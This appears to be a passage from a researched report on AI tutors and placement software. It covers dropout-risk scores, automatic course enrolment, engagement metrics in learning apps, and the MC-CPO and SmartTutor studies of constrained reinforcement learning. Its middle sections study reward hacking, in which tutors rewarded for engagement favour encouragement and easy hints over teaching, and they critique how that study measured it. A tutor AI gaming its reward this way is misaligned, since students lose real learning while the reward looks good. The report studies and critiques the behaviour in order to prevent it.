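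The scores sorted students fairly well. About 97% of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those labelled high-risk. But The Markup's *Stitching Your Own Safety Net* (2023) reports that nearly three-quarters of the system's predictions that a student would not graduate on time were wrong. Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts* gives a false-alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students.

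The state's education department defended the system as a way to get help to students in time. To test this, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and below the cutoff between risk labels. The higher-risk label may have raised on-time graduation by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2% to 12%, so it may have had no effect. They also found that choosing whole schools and districts for help would have worked about as well as choosing students by their individual scores.

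Nobody knows whether the labels also did harm. The Markup's reporters warned that they might lower teachers' opinions of students of colour. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that no one systematically recorded how schools responded to the scores. The case is therefore not evidence that a red label led to easier courses.

A student's race does not change as the student learns. If a placement algorithm used race as an input, two students with identical answers could get different levels, and no number of right answers would remove that part of the difference. A simple hard constraint would require placement to depend only on the student's own work. This would not remove every difference between groups, since earlier schooling affects that work.

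### Automatic enrolment in advanced courses

Some school systems automatically place students who score above a set cutoff in the advanced course unless the family declines. Blad counts ten US states that will require this for eighth-grade algebra. The cutoffs vary widely, and so do the outcomes researchers have measured.

| Place | Who qualifies | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | Students at the top level of the state test | 92% of qualifying students in an advanced course in 2025–26 |
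| Dallas, Texas | Roughly the top half of students statewide | Share taking Algebra I before high school up 11.7 percentage points |
| Washington State | Students who meet the state standard | Enrolment in any advanced course up 5 points, with no clear change in grades |
| Wake County | Students with a predicted chance of at least 70% of passing algebra, about three-quarters of the district | Large rise in ninth-grade geometry, no clear effect on test scores, lower course grades at first |

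The Dallas figure comes from *Closing the Gaps* (Vargas Castaño, Antoine and Miller, 2026), which compares the district with a weighted combination of other Texas districts and also summarises the Washington study. Texas has since prepared a statewide version for mathematics, starting in 2025–26. In Dallas, the gap in early algebra between Hispanic and white students narrowed substantially, but the gap between Black and white students did not change. One reason is that a smaller share of Black students qualified. An earlier summary of the work by Vargas Castaño and colleagues put the share at 38% of Black students, 59% of Hispanic students and 72% of white students.

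These rules address unequal treatment of students with similar scores. Schwartz (2025) reports that Black and Latino students with high mathematics scores are much less likely to get early algebra than white and Asian students with similar scores in the same schools. In Wake County, basing placement on predictions cut the gap between low-income students and equally skilled schoolmates by two thirds, and the racial gap was no longer statistically detectable. But students who have spent the year on below-grade material are unlikely to reach the top level of a grade-level test, so automatic enrolment does little for them.

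A legal requirement is also weaker than a hard constraint in software. The North Carolina Department of Public Instruction's *Advanced Courses in Mathematics* (2025) lists 5,557 qualifying students who were not in an advanced course. Seventeen districts placed 70% or fewer of their qualifying students, and two of those placed under 15%. The placement rate was 86% for Black students and 79% for English learners. The state could not tell whether families had declined or schools had not complied, and small districts reported a shortage of mathematics teachers. In 2018, soon after an earlier version of the law took effect, Wake County officials complained that students were entering advanced courses without having covered the material in between (Associated Press, 2018).

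### Rules for the tutor itself

A school could guarantee each student a share of grade-level work, for example at least five of every ten tasks. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule. The nearest evidence comes from Elizabeth, where schools chose different limits on below-grade work and different lengths of time for students to do grade-level work before the state test. Ready and colleagues found no relation between these choices and the schools' results, but five schools are too few to reveal a modest effect.

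In TNTP's simulation, students passed 28% of attempts when they did only grade-level work and 50% when the software chose skills they were ready for. If those rates held, guaranteeing grade-level work for half of 50 attempts would yield about 20 new skills, compared with 25 if the software chose every skill. The guarantee can also conflict with a prerequisite rule that blocks every grade-level task. The designer then has to decide which rule takes priority, or let the student do the grade-level task with a teacher's help.

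An expiry date would end a placement after, say, six weeks unless new evidence supported it. That evidence must include results from tasks above the assigned level, because more quizzes at that level would only repeat the loop. The check can be short: with the slip rate of 0.203 and guess rate of 0.209 from the earlier example, 81% of students who know a skill would get at least three of four tasks right, compared with 3% of students who do not know it. The tutor could run this check on a few important skills from the student's grade.

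The rule must also state what happens when the evidence is unclear, because defaults have large effects in schools. Vargas Castaño and colleagues cite a study of English learners in which changing the default significantly altered how many students left that status, although the standard for leaving stayed the same. If an unclear result returns the student to grade-level work, the school has to prove that a lower placement is needed. If the placement is renewed instead, its expiry date may have little effect.

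A third rule would forbid the software to move a student to a lower level without a teacher's approval. Students often move down even when they start at a high level. In Wake County, only about two-fifths of the students accelerated in seventh grade were still on the faster track in ninth. Some of those moves may have been sensible, since acceleration initially cut the chance of an A or B by about 40 percentage points. Dougherty and colleagues did not test whether requiring a teacher's approval would have kept more students on the track or served them better.

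Upward moves should not need the same approval. Before Wake County's rule, teachers and counsellors helped decide placement, and low-income students spent less time in accelerated courses than schoolmates predicted to do equally well. The software could therefore move students up without approval and only propose moves down. While a proposed move is under review, the tutor could still give a struggling student easier tasks for a lesson or two.

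## What a tutor learns to do when it is rewarded for engagement

Engagement is a common proxy reward because software can measure it immediately and easily, by counting opened stories, finished lessons, minutes or return visits. For example, the language-learning company Duolingo has released data on whether learners responded to a practice reminder within two hours. Learning takes much longer to measure, too long for a company that compares versions of its app every day. In *The effectiveness of Duolingo in developing receptive and productive language knowledge*, Smith, Jiang and Peters (2024) studied the reading, writing, listening and speaking of 48 learners of Spanish over three months.

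Research on educational recommenders also relies on measures that are quick to collect. In *Learning Outcomes, Assessment, and Evaluation in Educational Recommender Systems*, Askarbekuly and Luković (2024) reviewed 28 papers and found that the most common optimisation target was relevance, judged from users' ratings. Fewer than half the papers optimised any measure of learning, and only a third tested learning outcomes, mostly within a university course.

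Engagement and learning often rise together, since a student who never opens the app learns nothing from it. But software can also increase engagement without teaching the student more, for example by setting easier tasks or giving more praise.

### Story recommendations in Freadom

Freadom is an Indian app for children aged 3 to 12 who are learning to read in English. *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-week randomised trial run with the app's developer in 2021. The control group saw stories that editors had chosen for each grade. For the treatment group, one section of the app ranked stories by each child's predicted engagement, based on all users' records. Finishing a story counted as 1, starting but not finishing it as 0.5, and only clicking on its description as 0.3.

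The trial included 7,750 children, of whom 3,023 opened the app during the two weeks. Engagement rose by 60% in the personalised section and by 14% (95% range about zero to 28%) across the whole app. The absolute change was small, because few children used the personalised section. Over the two weeks, children in the treatment group finished an average of 2.25 stories, compared with 1.89 in the control group, and read for about two and a half minutes longer.

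Agrawal and colleagues did not measure learning, and they could not tell what the children would otherwise have done with the extra time. According to *Digital interventions and habit formation in educational technology* (2023), three to five comprehension questions follow each story in the app. These questions could provide a measure of learning, but they are optional, so the scores would describe only the children who chose to answer.

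Freadom's engagement score can also rank a story that children finish below one that they only click on. If every child clicks on a story's description and goes no further, the story averages 0.3. If a quarter of children finish another story and the rest ignore it, that story averages 0.25. There was no sign of this problem in the trial, where the number of finished stories in the personalised section rose by 78%, more than the engagement score did.

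### A recommender test that recorded mastery

In *An Outcome-Based Educational Recommender System*, Askarbekuly, Fayzrakhmanov and colleagues (2025) recorded engagement and quiz results in the same experiment. For two weeks, they randomly assigned about 5,700 users of NamazApp, which teaches beginners the Muslim prayer, to one of three methods for choosing material.

| How the app chose material | Sessions per learner | Recommendations clicked | Mastery score |
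|---|---|---|---|
| What learners with similar histories used | 6.16 | 30.3% | 0.39 |
| A fixed order set by the app's team | 5.63 | 30.3% | 0.46 |
| Links between material and learning goals | 5.02 | 30.1% | 0.42 |

The method that brought learners back most often had the lowest mastery score. A company that compared the methods only by sessions would have chosen it. Click rates were almost identical, so they would not have helped the company choose a better one.

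However, Askarbekuly and colleagues did not show that the differences were statistically significant. Their mastery score also gives a zero for any quiz a learner never tried. The fixed order may have led more learners to take the quizzes without teaching them more.

### Duolingo's reminders, streaks and measures of use

Duolingo uses a bandit algorithm to choose practice reminders. The algorithm repeatedly picks from the same set of messages and gradually favours those that have led learners to complete a lesson. The developers began with the results of about 200 million reminders. They compared each message only with others sent to the same type of learner, because some learners practise whatever message they get. They also made the algorithm less likely to repeat a recent message, because the novelty wears off.

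Duolingo reports that within weeks of the change, more learners completed lessons and did so more often. The algorithm also helped tens of thousands of new learners return. The newsletter Normcore Tech lists lessons completed and the share of users who came back among the test's outcomes. None of these outcomes measures whether learners knew more of the language.

A streak is the number of consecutive days a learner has practised. Duolingo presents it as a way to build a habit. According to Khan Academy's *Keeping your streak alive*, one practice problem a day is enough to keep a streak going, so a 100-day streak could mean 100 problems or several thousand. Khan Academy reports that students who use its streaks and levels advance faster, but these students may have been more motivated to begin with.

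The argument for streaks is that students who quit learn nothing further. Duolingo says a quick challenge is better than a missed day. This is plausible, because a short session that keeps a student practising for another year could be worth more than a long session today. Testing this would require following students for that year and measuring more than the number of days they practised.

Duolingo has changed its main measure of use twice. Its researchers do study learning directly, but their studies are too slow to guide daily experiments. The company first counted sessions, which favoured short, easy ones, since a learner with 15 minutes can finish five easy sessions or three hard ones. It then counted time, but a small group of very active learners dominated the total. The present measure is roughly

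time spent learning well = minutes on the main path + 0.5 × minutes in other lessons.

Duolingo's measure gives extra weight to lessons on the main path, which introduce new material. To support this, Duolingo cites an independent study in which the number of completed lessons was the strongest predictor of learning gains. This link might weaken if the app pushed people to complete lessons they would otherwise have skipped. The measure also rewards time spent, so if a redesign taught the same material in six minutes instead of ten, the score would fall unless learners spent the saved time on more lessons.

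### The complaint about Prodigy

Prodigy is a mathematics game for children aged 6 to 14, who answer questions to win battles in a fantasy world. In 2021, the advocacy group Campaign for Commercial-Free Childhood and 21 other organisations asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate the game (*Request for Investigation of Deceptive and Unfair Practices*). Schools used the game for free, while families could pay up to about $107 a year for a membership with extra rewards. The school version did not advertise membership, but it encouraged children to play at home, where the free version did advertise it.

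Prodigy argued that students who played longer answered more questions, so engagement was the key to more practice. In 19 minutes of the free home version, the campaigners counted 16 advertisements for membership and four mathematics problems, or about 13 problems an hour, though a single session may not be typical. The complaint concerns the game's design and does not show that Prodigy trained software to increase playing time.

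Researchers at Johns Hopkins University measured learning in a Prodigy-funded study. According to Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, they estimated that a student would have to spend 30 to 40 hours answering 888 questions to gain one point on a standardised test. They found this small benefit only for play at school and no significant relationship for play at home. In an earlier company study, students answered 41% of their questions at home.

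A child's progress in the game was also a poor guide to learning. The researchers saw that students who kept answering incorrectly could still move around the game and enter battles. Paying members reached higher levels than other students with the same number of right answers.

The complaint presents only one side, and the Johns Hopkins team studied just two schools. *Popular Interactive Math Game Prodigy Is Target of Complaint* (Klein, 2021) reports that the company vehemently disputed the charge of aggressive marketing. The commission does not have to investigate a complaint.

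### Students who game the tutor

Students respond to rewards too. When Duolingo's monthly challenges depended on points, some learners spent the last days of the month collecting points in bulk. Duolingo changed the challenges to reward varied daily activities instead. It also raised the points for lessons on the main path, which added about 1.8 million minutes of use a day, though this figure again doesn't measure what learners remembered.

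Olukola and Rahimi cite 2004 and 2008 work by Baker and colleagues on students who game tutors. Training a tutor on engagement could encourage this. If some students finish more tasks by asking for hints until the answer appears, a tutor rewarded for finished tasks would learn to give hints more freely. Its measured performance would improve while these students did less of the thinking.

### The SmartTutor simulation

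Companies rarely publish how a tutor's behaviour changes when they change its reward. Olukola and Rahimi tested this in SmartTutor, the simulation mentioned earlier in which encouragement raised engagement most but added nothing to mastery. The tutor teaches 27 Python programming concepts, arranged in a prerequisite graph. At each step it chooses one of eight actions, which the researchers rated for cognitive demand from 0 (encouragement) to 1 (a challenge).

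The simulated students had three profiles. Struggling learners began with a mastery of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, average learners with 0.15 and advanced learners with 0.30. Struggling learners gained 20% less than average learners from the same action, and advanced learners 20% more. The researchers compared four versions of the tutor:

- The engagement version earned reward only for engagement.
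- The mastery version earned reward only for gains in mastery.
- The mixed version gave a weight of 0.3 to engagement, 0.5 to mastery and 0.2 to whether the action suited the student.
- The constrained version used the mixed reward and also had to follow two of the four safety rules below.

Each version taught each profile in ten sessions of 150 interactions, which makes 18,000 interactions in total. The four rules were as follows:

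- **C1, structure:** the tutor may teach a concept only if the student has mastered its prerequisites.
- **C2, progress:** over any ten interactions, mastery of the concepts that are open but not yet mastered must rise by at least 0.0023 on average.
- **C3, behaviour:** over any ten interactions, the average cognitive demand must be at least 0.4.
- **C4, alignment:** after the first ten interactions, total engagement reward may not exceed 1.2 times total mastery reward, once both are on a common scale.

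Only C1 and C3 restricted the constrained tutor while it ran. The researchers checked C2 and C4 afterwards from the records. The table shows how often each version chose each action.

| Action (cognitive demand) | Engagement | Mixed | Mastery | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement (0) | 25.8% | 32.6% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| Simple explanation (0.2) | 16.6% | 13.0% | 27.3% | 12.2% |
| Hint (0.3) | 26.8% | 6.2% | 7.5% | 14.2% |
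| Detailed explanation (0.4) | 3.3% | 5.7% | 40.2% | 13.5% |
| Knowledge check (0.5) | 2.6% | 5.0% | 2.7% | 10.9% |
| Example (0.5) | 20.6% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 18.4% |
| Exercise (0.8) | 3.1% | 4.8% | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Challenge (1) | 1.3% | 2.8% | 5.7% | 8.6% |

The engagement version rarely asked students to work alone. Exercises and challenges together made up 4.4% of its actions. The mixed version encouraged students even more often than the engagement version did, although mastery had the largest weight in its reward.

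The weights of the mixed reward are misleading because the researchers multiplied changes in engagement by 3 and changes in mastery by 100 before applying the weights. Encouragement could earn 0.3 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.72 from engagement, while an action that raised mastery by 0.01, roughly the size the researchers describe, earned 0.5 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.50 from mastery. The average mastery gain was even smaller, about 0.003 per interaction in the mastery version, so encouragement was often the better choice under the mixed reward.

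A larger weight on mastery might have reversed the order. Olukola and Rahimi tested only one set of weights and acknowledge this limit. Their result shows only that a mixed reward can fail.

The mixed version's higher rate of encouragement may also be partly due to chance. When the researchers removed C3 from the constrained version, some sessions settled on a single action for 85% to 93% of interactions, and in one of them that action was encouragement. If the mixed version behaved the same way, about three sessions out of 30 settling on encouragement would fully explain why its rate was higher than the engagement version's.

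### What the severity index measures

The researchers combined reward and rule-breaking into one number, the Reward Hacking Severity Index:

severity = (R / R_max) × √[(v₂² + v₃² + v₄²) / 3].

R is the total reward a version earned, and R_max is the highest total among the four versions. The values v₂, v₃ and v₄ are the rates at which the version broke C2, C3 and C4. The index leaves out C1, which the researchers treated as unbroken in every version. A version scores high only if it earns a lot of reward and often breaks the other rules.

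| Result | Engagement | Mixed | Mastery | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward relative to the highest total | 1.000 | 0.524 | 0.319 | 0.433 |
| Broke C2 (progress) | 53.8% | 51.7% | 25.0% | 21.4% |
| Broke C3 (cognitive demand) | 70.8% | 58.0% | 39.1% | 5.8% |
| Broke C4 (engagement against mastery) | 67.7% | 70.4% | 32.9% | 34.5% |
| Severity index | 0.645 | 0.317 | 0.105 | 0.102 |

The index partly measures behaviour that the constraints enforce, because the constrained tutor had to follow C3, one of the three rules in the index. If we leave C3 out and average the other two rates in the same way, the rule-breaking part of the index is 0.61 for the engagement version, 0.62 for the mixed version, and 0.29 for both the mastery and constrained versions. The constraints still look useful compared with the mixed reward alone, but they no longer have an advantage over rewarding mastery.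 Even with C3 included, the difference between the constrained and mastery versions was not statistically significant.

The reward part of the index is harder to defend, because each version earned its total under a different reward. The mastery version's total of 47.5 matches its gain in mastery multiplied by 100. Multiplying by 200 instead would have doubled its index from 0.105 to 0.21 for the same behaviour. The choice of units also affects the comparison between the engagement and mixed versions. The mixed version's index is half as large, but nearly all of that apparent improvement comes from its lower total reward, since the rule-breaking part fell only from 0.645 to 0.606.

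The thresholds also affect the scores. The researchers set the C2 threshold so that the mastery version would fail it a quarter of the time. An earlier threshold of 0.02 had made every version fail every time. When they raised the C3 threshold from 0.4 to 0.45 and rescored the same sessions, the mastery version did better than the constrained one.

### How little the simulated students learned

Mastery gains barely differed between the versions. Averaged over the 27 concepts, struggling learners gained between 0.010 and 0.014, and advanced learners between 0.013 and 0.022. The differences between the constrained and mixed versions were not statistically significant for any profile.

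No struggling learner mastered a concept under any version of the tutor because the sessions were too short. With the constrained tutor, a struggling learner's gains totaled about 0.35 across all concepts. Even if all of that had gone into one concept, its mastery would have risen from 0.05 to 0.40, well below the 0.7 required for mastery. The simulation therefore shows which actions a tutor chooses early on, but gives little evidence about whether the constraints help students complete a course.

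The results also depend on the assumption that encouragement teaches nothing. Olukola and Rahimi call this a worst case and accept that well-timed encouragement may keep a real student working. Their simulation could not show this benefit, because every session lasted 150 interactions and no student could give up. In the Taipei programming course, by contrast, the gains in learning seem to have come from greater engagement.

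Whether encouragement is worthwhile depends on how much longer it keeps students working. If 12.2% of a tutor's actions are encouragement, a session must last 14% longer to include as many other actions as a session without encouragement. At 32.6%, it must last 48% longer. A 14% increase seems possible for a student who is close to quitting, but a 48% increase would require encouragement to have a large effect.

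The simulation also raises doubts about how reliably C3, the rule on cognitive demand, worked. The constrained tutor still broke it in 5.8% of cases. When the researchers switched off C1, the prerequisite rule, and left C3 on, the tutor broke C3 in 60.4% of cases. They suggest that C1 had made the tutor vary its actions more, but that does not explain why C3 failed to prevent low demand while it was active. A hard constraint should not depend on another rule to work.

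### Right answers without a recorded gain

In *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi also looked for a gap between engagement and learning in real data. They counted interactions in which a student answered correctly but the student's estimated mastery did not rise. These made up 90,485 of the 340,988 interactions they analysed (26.5%) on Junyi Academy, the Taiwanese platform, and 6,269 of 199,605 (3.1%) in XES3G5M, a dataset from a Chinese mathematics tutor.

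The two rates are hard to compare because they rest on different measures of mastery. For Junyi, the researchers used the platform's record of when a student moved up a level. For XES3G5M, they used a running average of right and wrong answers. A right answer raises that average unless it is already at its maximum, so a low rate for XES3G5M was almost certain. The researchers attribute the difference to the students, who answered 65% of questions correctly on Junyi and 83% in XES3G5M. But only right answers can count toward the rate, so a higher share of them should, if anything, raise it.

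A right answer can be useful even when it does not move a student up a level. In the earlier BKT example, a student needed four right answers in a row to reach the mastery threshold. A platform that recorded only mastery would show no gain for the first three, although each one raised the estimate and the fourth would not have reached the threshold without them. A right answer can also help a student remember a skill that has no higher level available.

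Some of these interactions were probably wasted, since students in simulations often do several tasks on a skill after learning it. The Junyi figure cannot show how many. To find out, researchers could randomly assign some students to skip these extra tasks and test everyone several weeks later.

The data are also weak evidence of reward hacking, in which a tutor scores well on its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. They are based on counts of students' answers and do not show that either platform had trained its software to increase engagement. They do suggest that a tutor rewarded for right answers could collect many of them without a matching rise in recorded mastery.

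### Rules against empty engagement

The simplest remedy in the simulation was to leave engagement out of the reward. The mastery version used encouragement in only 1.9% of interactions, even though no rule prohibited it. This would be harder to do with a real tutor, because only the learner model's estimate of mastery is available, and training can exploit that estimate too. In the BKT example, even a wrong answer on the first task raised the estimate. A tutor rewarded for such increases could earn reward by setting a task on one new skill after another, whether or not the student learned anything.

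A minimum level of cognitive demand covers more kinds of low-effort teaching, but C3 only limits the average, so a tutor can satisfy it with six messages of encouragement and four challenges, which average exactly 0.4. The rule can also reject useful teaching. The mastery version broke C3 in 39.1% of cases, mostly because it explained so much, yet its students learned about as much as those of the constrained version.

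A direct cap on encouragement is easier to check. For example, the software could allow at most one encouraging message in any ten actions, whatever the reward. This would still leave room to support a student who is close to giving up. But a tutor rewarded for engagement would then switch to the next most engaging action, so the designer would also have to watch for too many hints or examples.

Neither rule controls what students do with the tasks they get. A student who guesses through an exercise has done little thinking, but the exercise still counts as 0.8 on the demand scale. To detect guessing, the software needs evidence from the student's work, such as the time before each answer or the result of a later question without hints.

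## Removing forbidden actions before the tutor chooses

An action mask enforces rules such as a prerequisite or a cap on encouragement by removing every forbidden action before the policy chooses. The software sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to one.

### How a mask works

A policy trained by reinforcement learning usually gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Write f(s, a) for the score of action a in situation s, and A(s) for the set of actions that the rules allow there. The masked policy is

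π(a | s) = exp(f(s, a)) / Σ exp(f(s, b)) if a is in A(s), and 0 otherwise,

where the sum runs only over the allowed actions b.

The student in the earlier example is at 0.97 on linear equations and 0.60 on factorising. Quadratic equations require both skills at a threshold of 0.95, so the student cannot get them yet. Linear equations and factorising have no prerequisites. The policy gives quadratics the highest score, perhaps because students find them engaging.

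| Task | Score | No mask | Mask, factorising at 0.60 | Mask, factorising at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equations | 0 | 9% | 27% | 9% |
| Factorising | 1 | 24% | 73% | 24% |
| Quadratic equations | 2 | 67% | 0% | 67% |

The mask does not make the policy better at choosing among the allowed tasks. Factorising is 2.7 times as likely as linear equations in every column, whether or not that ratio suits the student.

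Programmers usually build a mask by replacing the score of each forbidden action with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, and then calculating the probabilities in the normal way. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gave the first detailed account of this technique, which developers of game-playing software already used.

### Why the mask belongs in training

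Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in a simple strategy game about gathering resources. With a mask, the software earned the full reward of 40 on all four map sizes. With a penalty for invalid actions, it did so only on the smallest map, and with just one of the four penalty sizes. On the larger maps, its average reward never exceeded 1. When the researchers removed the mask after training, the reward fell to between 17 and 34, and the software tried many invalid actions. A tutor trained with a mask would likewise need to keep using it, because the tutor's policy may not have learned the rule.

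Training without a mask can also distort the choice among allowed actions, as Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. An action does worse than the alternatives in situations where it is invalid, so training lowers its score there. The score also falls in situations where the action would be valid, because a neural network uses the same internal numbers for many situations. They proved that, under certain conditions, the action's probability shrinks exponentially before the software first reaches a situation where the action is valid. They found the same pattern in experiments with computer games.

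A tutor trained without a mask could learn to avoid topics that are still closed to a student and go on avoiding them after they open. This would mostly affect the last topics of a course, which stay closed to most students for most of the year. Nobody seems to have tested this in a tutor.

### How MC-CPO combines a mask with cost budgets

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated choices in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. A constrained Markov decision process adds costs, each with a budget. MC-CPO, the training method by Olukola and Rahimi, treats tutoring as a process of this kind and adds a mask that opens as the student learns. Its reward counts only engagement. Training repeats the following steps:

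1. The software reads the estimates of mastery and opens every concept whose prerequisites have reached the threshold, which was 0.7 in the larger simulations.
2. The masked policy chooses an action. When a concept has just opened, the software sometimes picks at random among the new concepts, because the policy might otherwise ignore them.
3. The student responds. The software updates its estimates and records the engagement reward and three costs: too little progress, too little cognitive demand, and engagement without a gain in mastery.
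4. At the end of the session, training adjusts the policy to raise the reward minus the weighted costs.
5. Training then raises the weight of each cost that exceeded its budget and lowers the weight of each cost that stayed below it.

If C is the total of one cost, d its budget and β a small step size, the last step is

new weight = max(0, old weight + β(C − d)).

With a budget of 10, a cost of 12 and a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.2, which makes the costly actions less attractive. If the cost later falls to 9, the weight drops by 0.1. The weights change more slowly than the policy so that the policy has time to adapt.

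The finished tutor still uses the mask to check every action. The weights affect only training, so a single session can go over budget.

Olukola and Rahimi prove three theorems about MC-CPO. The first is that the tutor can never break a prerequisite rule, which follows directly from the formula for the mask. The second is that training settles on a policy that meets the budgets, though not necessarily the best such policy. This second proof covers only problems small enough for the software to treat every situation separately. With neural networks, training met the budgets less reliably. In the simulation with 25 concepts, only eight of ten training runs met all three budgets, even with a tolerance of 10%. The third theorem compares MC-CPO with a post-hoc filter, which removes forbidden actions from an already trained policy.

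### The useless action in the five-concept test

The clearest comparison of the two methods comes from the five-concept simulation, in which only the budgets limited how often MC-CPO chose an engaging but useless action, while the post-hoc filter removed that action. Each session had five steps. The useless action earned a reward of 1, and choosing any open concept earned 0.6. If the student had not yet mastered that concept, choosing it gave them an 80% chance of doing so. The last column of the table follows from the costs that Olukola and Rahimi report for engagement without mastery.

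| Method | Share of useless actions | Total reward | Steps on which the student mastered a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 93% | 4.77 | 5% |
| MC-CPO | 30% | 3.54 | 47% |
| Post-hoc filter | 0% | 2.94 | 26% |

The cost budgets made the tutor choose the useless action about two-thirds less often, but only removing the action stopped it completely. A designer who wants a tutor never to take an action should therefore use the mask to remove it. A budget can come close to a ban in a very simple setting. MC-CPO chose the useless action 0.04% of the time in the one-step, two-action test case described earlier.

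MC-CPO earns more reward than the filter only because it takes the useless action, yet Olukola and Rahimi count the difference as an advantage. Later rewards count slightly less, so five steps at 0.6 add up to 2.94. Every tutor that avoids the useless action earns exactly that amount, and a tutor can earn more only by taking that action.

The last column is better evidence for MC-CPO. Its students mastered a concept on almost twice as many steps as students under the filter, even though MC-CPO wasted nearly a third of its actions. The filtered tutor often repeated concepts the student had already mastered. Every concept earned the same reward, and that tutor's training included no penalty for lack of progress.

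A designer could combine the two methods by masking the useless action and using a progress budget to guide the choice among the remaining ones. A tutor that never took the useless action and always set an unmastered concept would succeed on 80% of steps. The combination might bring a tutor closer to that rate, but Olukola and Rahimi did not test it.

### Is filtering a finished policy always worse?

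By the third theorem, a filtered policy can earn strictly less than the best policy that obeys the rules. The proof uses a two-step lesson. At the first step, the tutor can choose a useless action that earns 1, a useful action that leads to a smaller reward R at the second step, or a safe action that earns nothing. A tutor trained without constraints always chooses the useless action, which the filter then forbids. According to the proof, the filter cannot switch to the useful action, so the tutor earns 0 instead of R.

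The theorem's stated condition does not support this last step. It lets the filtered policy use any action that the original policy used *or that the rules allow*. The rules must allow the useful action, since otherwise no rule-abiding policy could earn R. A filter can therefore switch to the useful action, satisfy the condition and earn as much as the best policy. The proof would work if the filter could use only the original policy's actions and the safe one, but the result would then apply only to filters with a poor replacement for forbidden actions.

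The choice of replacement also seems to explain the filter's result in the one-step test, where the filter appears to have blocked the useless action without putting another in its place. The unconstrained policy chose the useful action, which earned 0.6, about once in 1,000 times. If the filter had removed the useless action and rescaled the probabilities, the tutor would have chosen the useful action every time and earned 0.6, the same as MC-CPO. The tutor instead earned 0.0005, which is close to 0.6 divided by 1,000.

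A filter can also run during training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if the filter is no stricter than necessary, the best policy trained with it performs as well in the long run as the best policy that never breaks the rules. The filter replaces an action only if the action could lead to a situation from which failure may be unavoidable. In tests of approximate versions on a simulated robot car, one version prevented every violation during training, and the car performed at least as well as with two other training methods.

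Together, these results support enforcing the rules during training, with either a mask or a filter. A filter added after training can still guarantee that the tutor obeys a rule, but the tutor then chooses among the allowed actions using preferences it formed while the forbidden ones were available, as in the five-concept test.

### Results based on records from two platforms

Olukola and Rahimi also trained tutors in simulations built from the records of Junyi Academy and XES3G5M, with 14 concepts each. On Junyi, MC-CPO lowered the engagement reward by 3.1% and raised the average gain in mastery per session by 18.3%. On XES3G5M, it lowered the reward by about 7% and raised the gain in mastery by 54%.

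In these tests, no training run on Junyi met all three budgets, and only 20% of runs on XES3G5M did. On Junyi, MC-CPO had the same cost for low cognitive demand as training without constraints, and a slightly higher cost for too little progress.

These tests also provide little evidence about filters. The filtered and unconstrained tutors had identical results because the researchers applied the same mask to both during evaluation.

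Records can show which concepts students attempted, how often they answered correctly and how far engagement and recorded mastery diverged, but not how a student would have answered a task that the platform never set. When a new policy chooses such a task, the student's response in the simulation is an assumption, and the measured gain in mastery depends on it. The simulation also cannot show whether a student would have become bored or stopped working.

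The XES3G5M records may have had very little influence on the results. For the unconstrained tutor, the reward, the severity index and all three costs match, after rounding, those from an earlier simulation of an invented 15-concept course. Two different sets of students and concepts would be very unlikely to produce five matching figures by chance. The gains of 18.3% and 54% are therefore best read as simulation results, not as estimates of what students on these platforms would learn.

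### Tests with real students

*Improving Learning & Reducing Time* (Shen, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2018) reports an early classroom test of a constrained policy in Deep Thought, a logic tutor at North Carolina State University. For each problem, the tutor decided whether the student would see a worked example or solve the problem. The instructors required students to solve the last problem of each level themselves, and to have at least one worked example and one problem to solve before it.

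These rules left the tutor little freedom because a level had only three or four problems. In a level of three, the tutor could freely choose the type of only the first problem. The second had to be of the other type, and the student had to solve the third.

A mask for such rules has to account for how each action limits later ones. For example, two worked examples in a row break no rule at the time, but in a level of three problems they make it impossible to meet the requirement for one problem of each type. Shen and colleagues therefore gave the policy a running count of both types and trained it on data from 570 earlier students, with a large penalty for breaking a rule. The tutor's program also enforced the rules.

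In the first experiment, 77 students got either a policy trained to raise test scores or random choices within the rules. Overall, final scores did not differ significantly. Among students who scored low on the first test, those with the trained policy averaged 57 on the final test and those with random choices averaged 39, but these two groups had only 15 and 17 students. Among students who scored high on the first test, the trained policy made no significant difference.

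The second experiment, with 139 students, included a policy trained to save time. Among students with low first scores, those using this policy finished in 3.0 hours on average, compared with 3.9 hours for those given random choices, and the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly.

This experiment also included a policy trained without the instructors' rules. The tutor could carry out this policy's choices only 51% of the time and otherwise used an alternative that obeyed the rules. Students taught this way did about as well as students whose tutor chose at random. This is the closest classroom parallel to filtering a finished policy, and Shen and colleagues suggest that the overruled choices may be one reason for the weak result. But the policy also came from a different training algorithm, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the filter. Because the tutor followed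 the instructors' rules in every group, the experiments do not show whether the rules helped students.

*Improved Performances and Motivation in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Clément, Sauzéon and colleagues, 2024) reports a later and larger trial, which randomly assigned 265 children aged 7 to 8 in 11 French primary schools to different versions of a mathematics tutor. One version, ZPDES, opened more activities as a child succeeded and favoured those on which the child was making progress. The other kept a single type of activity open until the child had succeeded on three of four tasks. The researchers had introduced ZPDES in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2013). It lets a teaching expert set rough limits on the order of activities.

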